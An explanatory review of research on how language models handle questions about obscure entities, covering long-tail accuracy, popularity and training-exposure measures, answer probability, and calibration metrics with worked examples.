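# Whether language models recognize when a question concerns an obscure entity

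## What does it mean for a language model to recognize an obscure entity?

A language model is a program that predicts how a given text is likely to continue. Assistants such as ChatGPT are language models trained further to answer questions. Many of those questions concern an *entity*, which is a named thing such as a person, film, city or song. Some entities appear in millions of documents and others in only a handful. A model that learns from documents therefore has a lot of information about a few entities and very little about most, and its answers may or may not reflect that difference.

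*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) uses the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?" as its worked example. PopQA, a test set built for *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022), includes a similar question about a Bosnian actor, "In what city was Zijah Sokolović born?" A model can respond to either question in four ways. It can name the right city, name a wrong city without qualification, name a wrong city with a hedge such as "possibly" or "I am not certain", or decline because it lacks the information, which researchers call *abstention*.

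A wrong answer stated without a qualifier does the most damage, because nothing in it distinguishes it from a right one. A version of OpenAI's GPT-3 correctly answered "Sarajevo" to the Sokolović question. When asked who directed *The White Suit*, a film by the Serbian director Lazar Ristovski, the same model named Sachin Kundalkar, an Indian director. Both replies were single sentences without a qualifier.

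### What a model takes from its training text

A model handles text as *tokens*, which are whole words or pieces of words. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, splits "Napoleon" into N, ap and oleon (Gottesman and Geva, 2024, *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*). At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which has 30,000 to 50,000 tokens in the models Gottesman and Geva studied. The program then picks one, often the most probable, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because the probabilities always add up to one, the model always has a most probable continuation, even for a name that never occurred in training. Training determines whether that continuation is an answer, such as a city, or an admission of ignorance.

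The same probabilities give the most direct measure of a model's confidence, its *answer probability*. *Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) averages the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so a three-token answer with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 gets a confidence of 0.8. Multiplying them instead gives 0.49, the probability of the whole string. This difference in method is one reason figures from different papers are not always comparable.

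The probabilities come from *parameters*, often billions of adjustable numbers. In *pretraining*, developers run the model over a vast amount of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. A model learns Dante's birthplace because many documents put Florence near his name, and each of them pushes the parameters in roughly the same direction. For Sokolović there are few such pushes, and later text may undo them. Pretraining produces a *base model*, which continues documents. *Post-training* on sample conversations and ratings of replies turns it into an assistant that answers questions. Developers can use the same methods to teach it to decline.

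Some entities appear in training text far more often than others, as can be seen in the few models whose makers publish that text. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, indexed the 7.4 trillion tokens behind recent versions of OLMo, an open model family. They counted mentions of people, places, organizations, artworks and products drawn at random from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. A few had very many mentions and most had few. Even countries follow this pattern. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports that mentions of 215 countries and territories in an earlier OLMo corpus approximate Zipf's law, under which frequency is inversely proportional to rank, so the tenth item gets about a tenth as many mentions as the first. Well-known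 subjects keep gaining mentions because writers return to what readers already know, and new texts quote and copy old ones.

The few well-covered entities form the *head* of the distribution, and the rest, which are the majority, form its *tail*. In the Wikidata sample used in *Beyond Questions* (2026), 62% of entities had fewer than 20 recorded statements and only 5% had 50 or more. Tests of factual knowledge long failed to reflect this because, as Mallen and colleagues point out, the common question sets of the time mostly covered popular subjects.

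### Accuracy falls toward the tail

Two groups, working independently in 2022, measured how an entity's obscurity affects a model's answers. For PopQA, Mallen and colleagues took about 14,000 facts from Wikidata, each a triple of subject, relation and object, and turned them into questions using one fixed template for each of 16 relations. Questions about the same relation therefore share their wording but differ in how famous the subject is. The group used monthly Wikipedia page views as a proxy for how often the web discusses an entity. Ten models answered from memory, and a response counted as correct if it contained an accepted answer.

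GPT-3 answered 35% of the questions correctly, and GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters, answered 25% correctly. Accuracy rose with popularity for nearly every relation. The correlation between the logarithm of page views and a correct answer was roughly 0.4 for the newest version of GPT-3 and roughly 0.1 for one of the smallest models, which had memorized little even about popular entities. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-NeoX scored 16% and GPT-3 scored 19%, hardly better than a 6-billion-parameter model, which scored 15% or 16% (the paper gives both figures). Mallen and colleagues concluded that increasing a model's size mostly improves its knowledge of popular things.

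Page views are an indirect measure of how much training text covers an entity. Kandpal and colleagues examined the training text itself, using software that links names in text to database entries on 2.1 terabytes of documents. For each question, they counted the documents that mention both the question's entity and the answer's entity. For the Dante question, these are documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The count is rough, since in a manual check of 300 question–document pairs, 33% of the documents contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. Accuracy was still strongly related to the count. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when the training text held about 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% when it held about 10,000.

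Kandpal and colleagues tested in two ways whether rare questions are simply harder. Human annotators who had the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the reverse of the models' pattern. Models that received the supporting paragraph in their prompt followed the human trend, so rare questions are hard for models because they lack the information. The researchers also trained a model of 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a chosen set of questions, about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had lost many documents, while both models did poorly on those that had few to begin with. This is the best evidence in either paper that exposure to information in training causes a model to know it, though it comes from one fairly small model.

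Mallen and colleagues found that accuracy on questions about obscure entities barely changed with model size, whereas Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on questions with under 100 relevant documents rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters. The rise was so slow that, by the calculation in the body of their paper, matching human performance would take more than 10<sup>18</sup> parameters (the introduction gives 10<sup>15</sup>). Li (2026) offers a way to reconcile these results in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. Across 93 open models tested on 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, a tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to accuracy overall, but 30 points in the fourth tier and only 2 in the most obscure. Larger models can answer more obscure questions, but whether a test detects this gain depends on how obscure its questions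 are. Li sorted the questions into tiers partly by which models could answer them, so the sorting itself produces some of this pattern.

Studies of training largely confirm the link between frequency and recall. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) examined six snapshots of OLMo saved during pretraining and found that the frequency of a fact strongly predicted its recall. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) found that when models continue pretraining on updated facts, they learn facts about frequent entities but later forget them, and they barely learn facts about rare ones. *LMEnt* (2025), which counts mentions of entities more carefully than string matching can, reports that frequency alone does not determine what a model learns or forgets; when a fact first appears in training may also matter.

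The trend is also a weak guide to any single entity. GPT-3 got Sokolović's birthplace right, for example, even though he is obscure. In Gottesman and Geva's tests, page views correlated at only 0.25 to 0.32 with a model's accuracy on questions about a particular entity, well below the correlation for a *probe*, a small predictor trained on the model's internal activations.

### Registering, lacking, acting

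The fall in accuracy as entities become more obscure is imperfect evidence on only one of three separate questions, though it is often cited as if it settled whether models know their limits.

Whether a model registers a name as unfamiliar is a question about its internal state. *Familiarity* here means how strongly the model's internal activity marks an entity as one it has encountered. A model could mark entities this way and still answer every question in the same tone.

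A model may lack the fact a question asks for even when the entity's name is familiar. GPT-3 named Florenz Ziegfeld as producer of *The Cocoanuts*, a Marx Brothers film whose producer in the Wikidata record is Walter Wanger. A model can also answer correctly about a name it has rarely seen. Mallen and colleagues found that accuracy on questions about an entity's country was high and showed no trend with popularity, apparently because names reveal the country. Another test set in their study asks for the capital of the canton of Marseille-Belsunce, which is Marseille. The document counts in Kandpal and colleagues separate familiarity with the name from knowledge of the fact more cleanly. Across all questions, the number of documents that mention the question's entity, whether or not they mention the answer, also predicts accuracy. But among questions where the entity and the answer appear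 together in fewer than five documents, more text about the entity did not bring more right answers.

A model may lack a fact either because it hasn't stored it or because it has stored it but fails to recall it, as Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the answer and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question placed after the text. To see whether it could recall the fact, they asked ordinary questions in different phrasings and in both directions (where did this band first play, which band first played there). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts by this measure, yet failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them without a reasoning step. For Gemini 3 Pro, the share of facts stored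 fell only from 99.5% on the most-viewed fifth of pages to 94.5% on the least-viewed fifth, while recall of the stored facts fell from 84.6% to 63.3%.

In 2022, researchers mostly attributed errors about obscure entities to a lack of capacity, but the largest recent models often store facts of this kind and fail to recall them when asked a plain question. Everything in the test has a Wikipedia article, so even its least popular fifth is well above the most obscure entities in popularity. For those entities, a lack of capacity may still explain the errors.

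Accuracy figures don't show whether a model acts on either condition by hedging or declining to answer. PopQA, for example, gives zero to a confident error, a hedged error and an honest "I don't know" alike. A survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), reports that failures on rare subjects frequently take the form of fluent false statements with no expression of uncertainty. Refusals can also make a model look less knowledgeable than it is. Li, who recorded refusals separately from errors, found that accuracy in one line of Anthropic's models fell from 73.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 61.9% for Opus 4.8, and attributes the drop mainly to more frequent refusals. In *Beyond Questions*, DeepSeek V3.2 stated more facts, and more accurately, about popular entities than about obscure ones, while Llama 4 Scout supplied under 10% of the expected facts at every level of popularity.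 Refusals may explain Llama's flat result, so it isn't clear evidence against the rule that exposure brings knowledge. Li found that the same model scored like one a sixth of its size and suspects that it was heavily trained to refuse.

### When low accuracy does harm, and how to measure it

If a model is weak on obscure subjects, its user only has to search elsewhere for those answers, provided that the model's confidence is as low as its accuracy. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about famous people and gets 90 right, then answers 100 about obscure people and gets 20 right. If its confidence is 0.9 on the famous people and 0.2 on the obscure ones, a user or program can discard every answer below 0.5, which removes 80 errors and 20 right answers. If its confidence is 0.9 throughout, any threshold that removes the errors also removes all the right answers.

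Some models come closer to the second case. Ni and colleagues tested six models from 2023 and 2024 on three sets of questions about films, songs and basketball players, and found that the average answer probability was 0.765 when the answer was *wrong*. Answer probability is one of several kinds of confidence, which may not agree with each other. Others include *stated confidence*, the number a model gives when a user asks how confident it is, and *decisiveness*, how certain an answer sounds from its wording alone.

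A signal from outside the model can sometimes identify obscure entities instead. Mallen and colleagues built a system that fetched a Wikipedia passage only when the subject's page views fell below a threshold. It scored 46.5% on PopQA, higher than every method that treated all questions alike, and cut the cost of running GPT-3 by about half. A signal inside the model would also cover people who have no Wikipedia page.

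Three measures describe how well confidence tracks correctness, and four answers are enough to illustrate them. Rank the answers by confidence and let the model answer from the top down:

| Confidence | Answer | Share of questions answered so far | Errors among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | right | 25% | 0% |
| 0.7 | wrong | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | right | 75% | 33% |
| 0.3 | wrong | 100% | 50% |

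*Calibration* is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of answers held at 70% confidence, 70% should be right. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures departures from it. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

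We can sort the answers into two bins, one for confidence above 0.5 and one for confidence below it. The upper bin holds three answers with a mean confidence of 0.733 and an accuracy of 0.667, so the gap is 0.067. The lower bin holds one answer with a confidence of 0.3 and an accuracy of 0, so the gap is 0.3. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the answers gives an ECE of ¾ × 0.067 + ¼ × 0.3 = 0.125. A perfect score is 0, and the models in Ni and colleagues' study averaged 0.356.

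ECE can hide overconfidence on questions about obscure entities. Suppose a model answers 90 questions about famous entities and 10 about obscure ones, all with confidence 0.9, and gets 81 of the famous and 2 of the obscure ones right. All 100 answers fall into one bin with an accuracy of 0.83, so the ECE is only 0.07, even though confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.7 on the obscure questions. A model can even reach an ECE of zero by assigning its overall accuracy as the confidence for every answer, which doesn't help the user tell which answers to trust.

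*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking instead. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The table offers four such pairs. The right answer at 0.9 ranks above both wrong ones, while the right answer at 0.6 ranks above the wrong one at 0.3 but below the one at 0.7. The AUROC is therefore 3/4, or 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.0. Halving every confidence would leave the AUROC unchanged, so a high AUROC does not imply good calibration. Researchers also use it for other pairs of classes, such as to measure how well an internal signal separates real names from *fabricated entities*, invented names about which there is nothing to know.

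The last two columns of the table trace a *risk–coverage curve*. Risk is the error rate among answered questions, and coverage is the share of questions that the model answers. With a perfect ranking, both right answers would come first, and the risk would be 0%, 0%, 33% and 50% as coverage grows. Here the wrong answer at 0.7 ranks above a right one, so the error rate is already 50% when half the questions are answered. A model that declines on its own has a single combination of risk and coverage, and two models with the same accuracy over all questions can differ widely in how many errors they make.

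## Can a model tell how well known an entity is?

To test whether a model recognizes that an entity is obscure, researchers need a measure of obscurity that does not come from the model. The best candidate is *pretraining exposure*, the number of times the entity's names occur in the model's training text. Most developers keep that text private, so most studies use a public measure of *popularity* instead, usually one from Wikipedia. These measures match exposure, and each other, less closely than one might expect.

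### Measuring obscurity from outside

Page views record how often people look an entity up, which changes over time. Mozafari and colleagues give Greenland as an example of an entity that can become much more popular after a model's training text ends. Counting the later views overstates what the model had a chance to learn, so the researchers used only views from July 2015, when the public records begin, to December 2024, when OLMo's training text ends.

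Other studies count the Wikipedia language editions that cover an entity. Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) used this count in *Attention Satisfies* because they could not count facts in the training data, and they assumed that entities covered in more languages appear more often in training. The count is a coarse measure for obscure entities. The typical player in Ni and colleagues' basketball questions has articles in only seven to nine languages, so one or two more can rank a player above many others.

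*Beyond Questions* counts the statements Wikidata holds about an entity, which depends on how thoroughly volunteers have described it. Such counts can differ greatly from how often the entity appears in written text. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three measures across 35,868 entities: page views in 2024, mentions in a sample of 200,000 Wikipedia articles, and the number of facts in the paper's own database that point to the entity. Rank correlation is 1 when two measures put entities in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when they are reversed. It was 0.35 between page views and mentions, 0.31 between database facts and mentions, and 0.24 between database facts and page views.

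Some of that disagreement probably comes from errors in counting mentions. ESPN, the American sports broadcaster, had at least 15 database links but only one counted mention in the sample of 200,000 articles. It almost certainly appears more often, so the program may have searched for an uncommon form of the name.

*KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual errors, combines six statistics, including page views, number of statements and Wikipedia article length, into one popularity score. Combining measures can reduce the errors specific to each one, but not the errors they share. All six statistics come from Wikipedia, Wikidata or similar databases, so a person covered only by local newspapers looks obscure on all of them.

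Counting names in the training text avoids that problem but has others. "Buffalo" can mean a city, a football team or an animal, and the team also appears as "the Bills" or "the team". *LMEnt* tested name searches against an annotated copy of Wikipedia in which software had linked each mention to a particular entity. Searching for the standard name, with capitals as written, returned relevant passages 84% of the time when the researchers looked far down the results. When the search ignored capitals and included aliases, the figure fell to 27%. Aliases find more mentions, but in these tests they also brought in so many irrelevant passages that the standard name alone worked better.

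For a particular fact, the more useful count is the number of texts that mention both the subject and the answer, which Kandpal and colleagues used. For the largest *LMEnt* model, this count tracked accuracy on PopQA better than page views or counts of either entity alone did.

### Asking a model for its own estimate

Mozafari and colleagues could compare popularity with exposure directly because they had counted how often entities were mentioned in the training text of OLMo 3. They started with 5,000 entities of each of five types, from people to products, and counted aliases as well as names, after using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to filter out ambiguous aliases such as "us" for the United States. For each type, they kept the 200 entities with the fewest mentions and the 200 with the most, 2,000 in all. They left out the middle 92% because comparing every pair among 5,000 entities would have taken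 about 750 million prompts, compared with 4.8 million for 400.

Two OLMo models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, then judged popularity in two ways. In the first, each model gave every entity a score from 0 to 1000, and the researchers averaged three attempts. In the second, each model chose the more popular of two entities and gave a brief reason, and the majority of three attempts decided each pair. The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into a ranking by assigning each entity a strength and sorting the entities by strength. The chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths, so an entity with strength 3 beats one with strength 1 three times in four. An algorithm finds the strengths that make the observed choices most probable.

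The table shows how well each measure's ranking matched the ranking by exposure, averaged over the five types:

| Measure | All entities | 200 least mentioned | 200 most mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 |
| 7B model, 0–1000 score | 0.614 | 0.235 | 0.302 |
| 7B model, pairwise choice | 0.737 | 0.283 | 0.450 |
| 32B model, 0–1000 score | 0.753 | 0.243 | 0.358 |
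| 32B model, pairwise choice | 0.795 | 0.308 | 0.509 |

The correlations in the first column are high partly because the sample contains only two extremes. A measure that put all 200 frequent entities above all 200 rare ones, and ordered each group at random, would reach a correlation of 0.75, because group membership accounts for three quarters of the variance in rank. The 32B model's 0.795 therefore mostly shows that it can separate famous entities from very obscure ones. The study doesn't show how well it ranks the many entities in between.

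Within the obscure group, the 32B model's choices gave a correlation of only 0.31. The correlation was 0.48 for products but 0.14 for people, which is close to no relationship. Page views gave a lower correlation, at 0.10 overall and almost exactly zero for people.

Low correlations are partly to be expected here, because entities at the bottom of the list may differ by only a few mentions, and small counting errors can change their order. But such errors would lower every correlation in the column, so they don't by themselves explain why the models did better than page views. Shared names might explain it. If an obscure musician has the same name as many other people, a search overcounts mentions of the musician, and the model has also seen the name often. Page views are counted for a single article, so they don't have this error. Filtering aliases would not help if the musician's main name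 is the common one.

Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments follow exposure more closely than they follow Wikipedia popularity. Their published correlations don't test this directly, because none compares the models' judgments with page views. The 32B model's pairwise choices do correlate with exposure somewhat more strongly than page views do. For the 7B model, this holds within each group but not overall.

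These results also affect how to interpret studies that sort obscure entities by page views. If page views barely track exposure among obscure entities, a model's accuracy or confidence could fall steadily as exposure falls and still look flat when plotted against page views. Comparisons between famous and obscure entities are more reliable, because page views separate those two groups well.

Results also depend on how the question is asked. Among the 200 most-mentioned people, the 32B model's scores from 0 to 1000 correlated with exposure at only 0.13, while its pairwise choices reached 0.60. The scores may have done worse because the model gave many famous people similar high scores. A poor result from one kind of prompt therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the information.

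Popularity can also affect comparisons unrelated to it. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) finds that when models are asked which of two entities has the larger value for a numerical property, they often choose the more popular one instead of using figures they can recall.

A model's own popularity estimates carry some useful information. Ni and colleagues trained a small network to classify answers as right or wrong. It classified 77.1% of them correctly using answer probability alone. Accuracy rose to 79.0% when they added the model's estimates of how popular the question's entity and the answer are, and how often the two appear together. When they replaced those estimates with counts from Wikidata and Wikipedia, accuracy was 83.7%. The models' estimates provided a little under a third of the improvement that the outside data did.

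### Measuring familiarity without asking

Researchers can also look for familiarity in the probability a model gives to a name. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, a study mainly of multiple-choice questions, presented names without any question and averaged the log-probabilities of their tokens. For a name *e* made up of *L* tokens, the measure is

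$$\text{Fam}(e) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\log P(t_\ell \mid t_{<\ell})$$

where each token's probability depends on the tokens before it. If a name has two tokens with probabilities 0.001 and 0.5, their natural logarithms are about −6.9 and −0.7, and the score is −3.8. A score closer to zero means a more predictable name.

Across 22 open models, the rank correlation between this score and page views averaged 0.70, ranging from 0.51 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) to 0.85 for the largest (32 billion). Abdallah and colleagues take this as evidence that page views measure what models have absorbed. But nearly all the answer options in their study have Wikipedia pages, so the result provides little evidence about the most obscure entities. The score also applies to a string of text rather than a particular entity. For example, an unknown person called John Smith has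 a more predictable name than many celebrities with rare surnames.

Familiarity is also reflected in *attention*, the mechanism that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Yuksekgonul and colleagues asked Llama 2, an open model from Meta, in what year various basketball players were born, and recorded how strongly the model weighted the tokens of each player's name. From these weights alone, a regression predicted how many Wikipedia language editions covered players it had not been trained on. The rank correlation was at least 0.65 at all three model sizes. The prompts did not ask about fame, so this signal doesn't depend on the model judging popularity.

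The studies of name probability and attention both test against Wikipedia. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, instead used counts from the training text of two OLMo models and GPT-J, an older open model. They began with *linear representations* of relations. A model stores its information about "Miles Davis" in a long list of numbers, a vector. For some relations, such as which instrument a musician plays, one simple formula approximates the model's route from the musician to the instrument:

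$$\mathbf{o} \approx W\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{b}$$

Here **s** is the vector for the musician, **o** is the vector from which the model produces the instrument, and the matrix *W* and vector **b** are the same for every musician. The researchers estimated *W* and **b** from eight examples per relation. To check that the formula captures something the model uses, they edited the vector for Miles Davis to make the model answer "guitar" instead of "trumpet", and recorded how often such edits worked.

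The edits worked best for relations whose subjects and answers often appeared together in training, with a correlation of 0.82. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, they succeeded more than 90% of the time once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average. That threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J and about 4,000 for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo. Whether the appearances came early or late in training did not matter. These figures are averages over whole relations, so they don't set a minimum for learning a single fact. For example, stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average, and edits worked only 44% of the time. The larger OLMo still named the right constellation 84% of the time after seeing five examples.

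Merullo and colleagues then tried to infer how often a term occurred in training from how well the formula worked. For relations left out of the fitting, their regression came within a factor of ten of the true count about 70% of the time. On average, its predictions were off by a factor of about 8, compared with about 67 when it used only the model's accuracy and the log-probability of the right answer. The larger error is consistent with Abdallah and colleagues' result for names, because they scored names without a preceding question, whereas a rare answer can be highly probable after a question that points clearly to it.

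The method also partly transferred between models. When applied to GPT-J, a regression fitted on OLMo estimated the frequency of 65% of terms to within a factor of ten, compared with 31% for guessing the average frequency. It predicted 59 mentions of Caroline Bright, the mother of the actor Will Smith, and the true count was 48. But for Princess Diana, who was mentioned 27,094 times, it predicted 5,826 mentions when the input concerned Prince William and 131 when it concerned Prince Harry. Predicting how often a subject and its answer appeared together, which is closer to the exposure a question depends on, worked barely better than guessing the average.

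## Does a model give its answers lower probability when the entity is obscure?

Models give their answers somewhat lower probability when the entity is obscure, but probability falls much less than accuracy. Among wrong answers, the popularity of the entity in the question is only weakly related to confidence after controlling for two related measures. Most of this evidence comes from Ni and colleagues' study of films, songs and basketball players, and it depends partly on how they turn token probabilities into a single number.

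### What answer probability measures

Ni and colleagues average the probabilities of an answer's tokens, which can hide a token with low probability. Suppose a model answers "Sarajevo" in three tokens, S, ara and jevo, with probabilities 0.30, 0.95 and 0.99. The mean is 0.75. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) uses the product instead, which is 0.28. *I-CALM* (2026) uses the geometric mean, here the cube root of the product, which is 0.66.

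In this example the model was unsure only at the first token, where it was choosing between cities. The other two tokens complete the spelling, and they raise the mean from 0.30 to 0.75. If the city's name were a single token, its confidence would be 0.30 under all three methods. Common strings usually have their own tokens, while obscure names tend to break into more pieces. Averaging therefore probably raises confidence most for obscure answers, which may explain some of the overconfidence that Ni and colleagues report.

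Answer probability can also understate a model's confidence when it is split between names for the same thing. If a model gives "Mumbai" a probability of 0.5 and "Bombay" 0.4, the city's total is 0.9, but the answer "Mumbai" scores only 0.5. When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the probability can instead be misleadingly high. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) points out that the answer's tokens can be highly probable because they follow from wrong reasoning. Post-training can distort the probabilities further. According to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), the choice of measurement can change whether answer probability or stated confidence looks better for the same answers.

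### Confidence falls less than accuracy

Ni and colleagues asked models who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. The three sets contain about 11,000, 2,200 and 13,300 questions. By the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover them, the films are the best known and the players the most obscure. The table gives each model's accuracy, followed by its mean confidence:

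| Model | Films | Songs | Players |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 94% / 0.99 | 72% / 0.95 | 35% / 0.79 |
| Llama 3 8B | 72% / 0.90 | 36% / 0.79 | 13% / 0.60 |
| Qwen2 7B | 40% / 0.82 | 26% / 0.78 | 10% / 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21% / 0.75 | 12% / 0.79 | 4% / 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 47% / 0.88 | 25% / 0.87 | 7% / 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 44% / 0.88 | 19% / 0.84 | 8% / 0.80 |

Averaged over the six models, accuracy drops from 53% on films to 13% on players, while confidence drops only from 0.87 to 0.76. Qwen2.5 7B has slightly higher confidence on players than on films, although it gets only one player in 25 right.

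The sets differ in more than popularity, since a birthplace may be harder to learn than a director. Comparisons within each set avoid this problem. An earlier version of the paper, which covered three of the six models, reports nine rank correlations between the popularity of the question's entity and the model's confidence. All are positive, ranging from 0.15 to 0.41. In seven of the nine, popularity correlates more strongly with confidence than with accuracy. Ni and colleagues suggest that familiarity with the question can raise a model's confidence even when it doesn't know the answer.

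Accuracy rose faster than confidence as entities became more popular, so overconfidence was greatest for the most obscure ones. Popularity can still correlate more strongly with confidence than with accuracy, because correlation measures how consistently two quantities rise together, not how much they rise.

### Confidence in wrong answers

These correlations mix right and wrong answers. Models are right more often about popular entities, and right answers usually have higher probability, so confidence would rise with popularity even if popularity made no difference to confidence in a wrong answer. Ni and colleagues therefore also examined wrong answers alone. They compared three possible predictors of confidence:

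- the popularity of the entity in the question
- the popularity of the answer the model gave
- the number of Wikipedia documents that mention both

The three are related, since a famous film has more documents in which any director could appear. To separate them, the researchers used *partial correlation*, which measures the relationship between two quantities after removing what a third explains. They converted every quantity to ranks and used linear regression to predict both confidence and one of the predictors from the other two predictors. They then correlated the parts that the regressions failed to explain. With a single control *z*, the result is

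$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that a film's popularity correlates at 0.30 with confidence and at 0.60 with co-occurrence, and that co-occurrence correlates at 0.45 with confidence. Controlling for co-occurrence, the partial correlation between popularity and confidence is (0.30 − 0.27) / 0.71, or about 0.04. Nearly all of the original correlation disappears because popularity and confidence are both correlated with co-occurrence.

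The partial correlation between the popularity of the question's entity and the model's confidence in a wrong answer was about 0.05 for films and about 0.16 for players. How frequently the entity co-occurred with the model's answer was often a better predictor of confidence. When a model names the wrong director, the probability of that name therefore gives very little information about how famous the film is beyond what the other two measures provide.

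An obscure film appears in few documents, so it can share only a few with any director. If obscurity lowers confidence partly by limiting co-occurrence, controlling for co-occurrence removes that part of the effect. The full difference in confidence between wrong answers about famous and obscure films may therefore be larger than 0.05. It may not be much larger, because in four of the six models, at least half of the wrong film answers named someone who shared no Wikipedia document with the film. Co-occurrence was zero for all of those answers, so there was no variation among them to control for.

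### How a famous wrong answer gains probability

A likely explanation for confident errors is that each training document that names a director after a film title makes that name slightly more probable after other film titles, which favors famous directors. For a well-documented film, the many texts that pair it with its own director outweigh this effect. An obscure film has few such texts, so the model relies on weaker clues, such as the language of the title. If those clues fit dozens of directors equally well, the probability spreads across them and confidence is low. If one director dominates the texts that resemble the question, the model can give that name a high probability even though it has learned nothing about the film.

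Ni and colleagues tested part of this account by comparing the popularity of wrong and right answers. Across the five models other than ChatGPT, the wrong answer was more popular than the right one in 69–79% of errors about players' birthplaces, 48–64% of errors about films' directors and 44–60% of errors about songs' performers. A name chosen without regard to popularity would be more popular than the right one about half the time, or more often if models mostly fail on questions whose right answers are obscure. The tendency to name something famous is therefore clear for birthplaces but weak or absent for directors and performers.

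Co-occurrence is also less useful for basketball players than for films and songs. A simple threshold on the number of shared documents correctly classified about 87% of answers as right or wrong for films and songs, but only 62% for players. In 33–47% of errors about players, the wrong city shared more documents with the player than the true birthplace did. The equivalent figure for films was 5–10%. This is probably because articles about players also mention the cities where they studied and played.

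The popularity of the city was more informative. The cities ChatGPT named had articles in a median of 186 languages when it was wrong and 132 when it was right. It seems to have learned some smaller birthplaces and named large cities when it hadn't learned the answer. For Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, the popularity of the true birthplace predicted accuracy better than co-occurrence did, as would be expected if many of their right answers were lucky guesses of a big city.

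The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 did not clearly do better than the 7-billion-parameter version. The gap between mean confidence and accuracy was smaller in the larger model on films (0.44, compared with 0.54), but almost the same on songs (0.66 and 0.67) and players (0.72 and 0.74). Of the wrong film answers, 56% were more popular than the right one in the smaller model and 55% in the larger. Both models date from 2024, and much larger or newer ones could behave differently.

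### Correcting confidence with popularity data

The study shows only correlations, but these can help correct a model's confidence. The small network that Ni and colleagues trained to classify answers also gives a corrected confidence for each one. They fitted it to half of the answers for each model and question set. When the network used answer probability and all three popularity measures as inputs, mean confidence in wrong answers in the other half fell from 0.765 to 0.254, and expected calibration error fell from 0.356 to 0.050.

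Most of the improvement in calibration was possible without information about popularity. When the researchers gave the same network only the answer probability, calibration error was 0.052. *Isotonic regression*, a standard method, replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed at about that level. It reduced the error to 0.038 and lowered mean confidence in wrong answers to 0.305. A developer can therefore remove most of the overconfidence with a set of answers already marked right or wrong.

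Popularity mainly improved the ranking of answers. Isotonic regression adjusts confidence without reversing the order of any two answers, so it can't move a right answer above a wrong one that started higher. AUROC stayed at about 0.84 when the correction used answer probability alone and rose to 0.877 when it also used co-occurrence. Among film answers with similar confidence, the right ones shared on average about 10 to 16 more Wikipedia documents with the film than the wrong ones did. Co-occurrence therefore adds information about correctness beyond answer probability.

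These figures come from partly balanced data. Where a model's accuracy was below 25% or above 75%, the researchers discarded answers until half were right and half wrong. Without this balancing, the uncorrected calibration error was higher (0.513), but co-occurrence improved AUROC by almost the same amount, from 0.835 to 0.876. The correction worked less well on kinds of question it wasn't trained on. When the researchers trained it on one question set and applied it to another, calibration error was 0.147 with co-occurrence and 0.137 without, compared with 0.041 and 0.031 when they trained it on the same kind of question.

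To apply the full correction, a program needs the token probabilities for each answer, which some commercial services do not provide. It must also identify the entities in the question and the answer, look up how many language editions cover each, and search Wikipedia for documents that mention both. But a program that can find those documents could also read them, and a document that mentions both a film and its supposed director may well say who directed it. Counting shared documents is a crude way of checking the answer, which may be why it was the most useful of the three measures.

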